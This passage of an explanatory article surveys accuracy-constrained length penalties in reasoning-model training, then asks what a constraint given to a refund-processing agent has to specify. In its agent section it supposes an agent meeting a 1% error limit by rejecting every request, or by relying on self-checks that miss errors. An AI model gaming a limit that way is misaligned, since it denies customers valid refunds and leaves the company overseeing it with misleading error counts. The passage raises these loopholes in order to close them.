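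largest coefficient = share of wrong answers / (average length score − lowest length score)

The length score is zero for wrong answers and zero or less for correct ones. Suppose that in a group of ten answers, one long correct answer scores −1 and the others score zero. If five of the ten are wrong, the coefficient on the length score can be as high as 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 before training discourages the long correct answer. If only one is wrong, the maximum is 0.11. A fixed coefficient of 0.3 would therefore do no harm while the model is weak, but would discourage correct answers once it improved. *SmartThinker* adjusts the coefficient to prevent this. If all ten answers are correct, any length penalty discourages the longest, which may be what the developer wants.

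Other methods also make the penalty depend on accuracy. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one by Su and Cardie that adjusts the penalty coefficient during training as the model's accuracy changes. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) first centred the penalties in each group of answers on zero, so that the group's total reward could rise only if the model became more accurate. The model still sometimes lost accuracy by shortening its reasoning. The paper then penalised length only in groups where the share of correct answers reached a cutoff, and rewarded longer reasoning in the others. This cutoff acts much like an accuracy requirement for each question.

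*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) makes accuracy a constraint in the optimization problem. Its method, PALU, lowers the token budget as long as the model meets the required performance, and uses a multiplier to penalise any shortfall.

Two other methods maximise performance subject to a limit on answer length. *Leash* (2025) starts with a maximum length for every answer but relaxes it to a limit on the average length, which is easier to enforce in training. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average by design, because a mathematical olympiad problem needs more tokens than simple arithmetic. Averaging suits tokens better than harm, because a token saved on one question offsets an extra token on another.

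Limits on length may need tuning too. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos, using an adaptive weight to control the average length of its answers. For a fair comparison with their own method, the researchers had to tune the target length until both methods produced answers of about the same length. They ended up with a target of 2,500 tokens in training. A developer who cares about length in actual use may also have to tune the target.

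### What an instruction to an agent has to settle

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages. Suppose a company asks one to process 1,000 refund requests as cheaply as possible, with errors on at most 1% of them. This probability constraint is incomplete, so the agent could follow it in very different ways.

The company hasn't defined what counts as an error. If only wrong payments count, the agent can meet the limit by rejecting every request. Han's separate limit on refusing harmless requests closes the same loophole. The company also has to decide who counts the errors. If the agent's own checks miss half of them, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%.

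The 1% could apply to each action, each request or the whole job. If a request takes 20 actions and each independently fails 1% of the time, about 18% of requests contain at least one failure. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the limit to conversations with no fixed end, but gives less weight to harm in later exchanges.

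If the agent learns while it works, the company must also decide whether the limit applies during learning. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training to meet the limits, including the altered versions that researchers run only to collect feedback.

A limit on the average over all 1,000 requests would let the agent mishandle all ten requests in a foreign currency, as long as it got everything else right. A separate 1% limit for each currency would rule this out, but ten requests are far too few to verify that the agent meets it. The company could instead have the agent pass on any request where its confidence is below 99%, but this works only if the agent's confidence is well calibrated.

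The agent may also become unable to meet the limit. If it has made 15 errors in the first 500 requests, the final rate will be at least 1.5% even if it makes no more mistakes. Every remaining plan breaks the limit, so the limit no longer gives the agent any reason to prefer a careful plan to a careless one. The method of Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues returns no model in such a case, and the developer can go back to an earlier one. An agent halfway through a job has no equally safe fallback, because stopping leaves 500 customers without an answer. The company has to decide in advance whether the agent should stop, continue with as few errors as possible, or ask a person. If the agent should ask, the company also has to decide what it may do while it waits, since some refunds may have a legal deadline.
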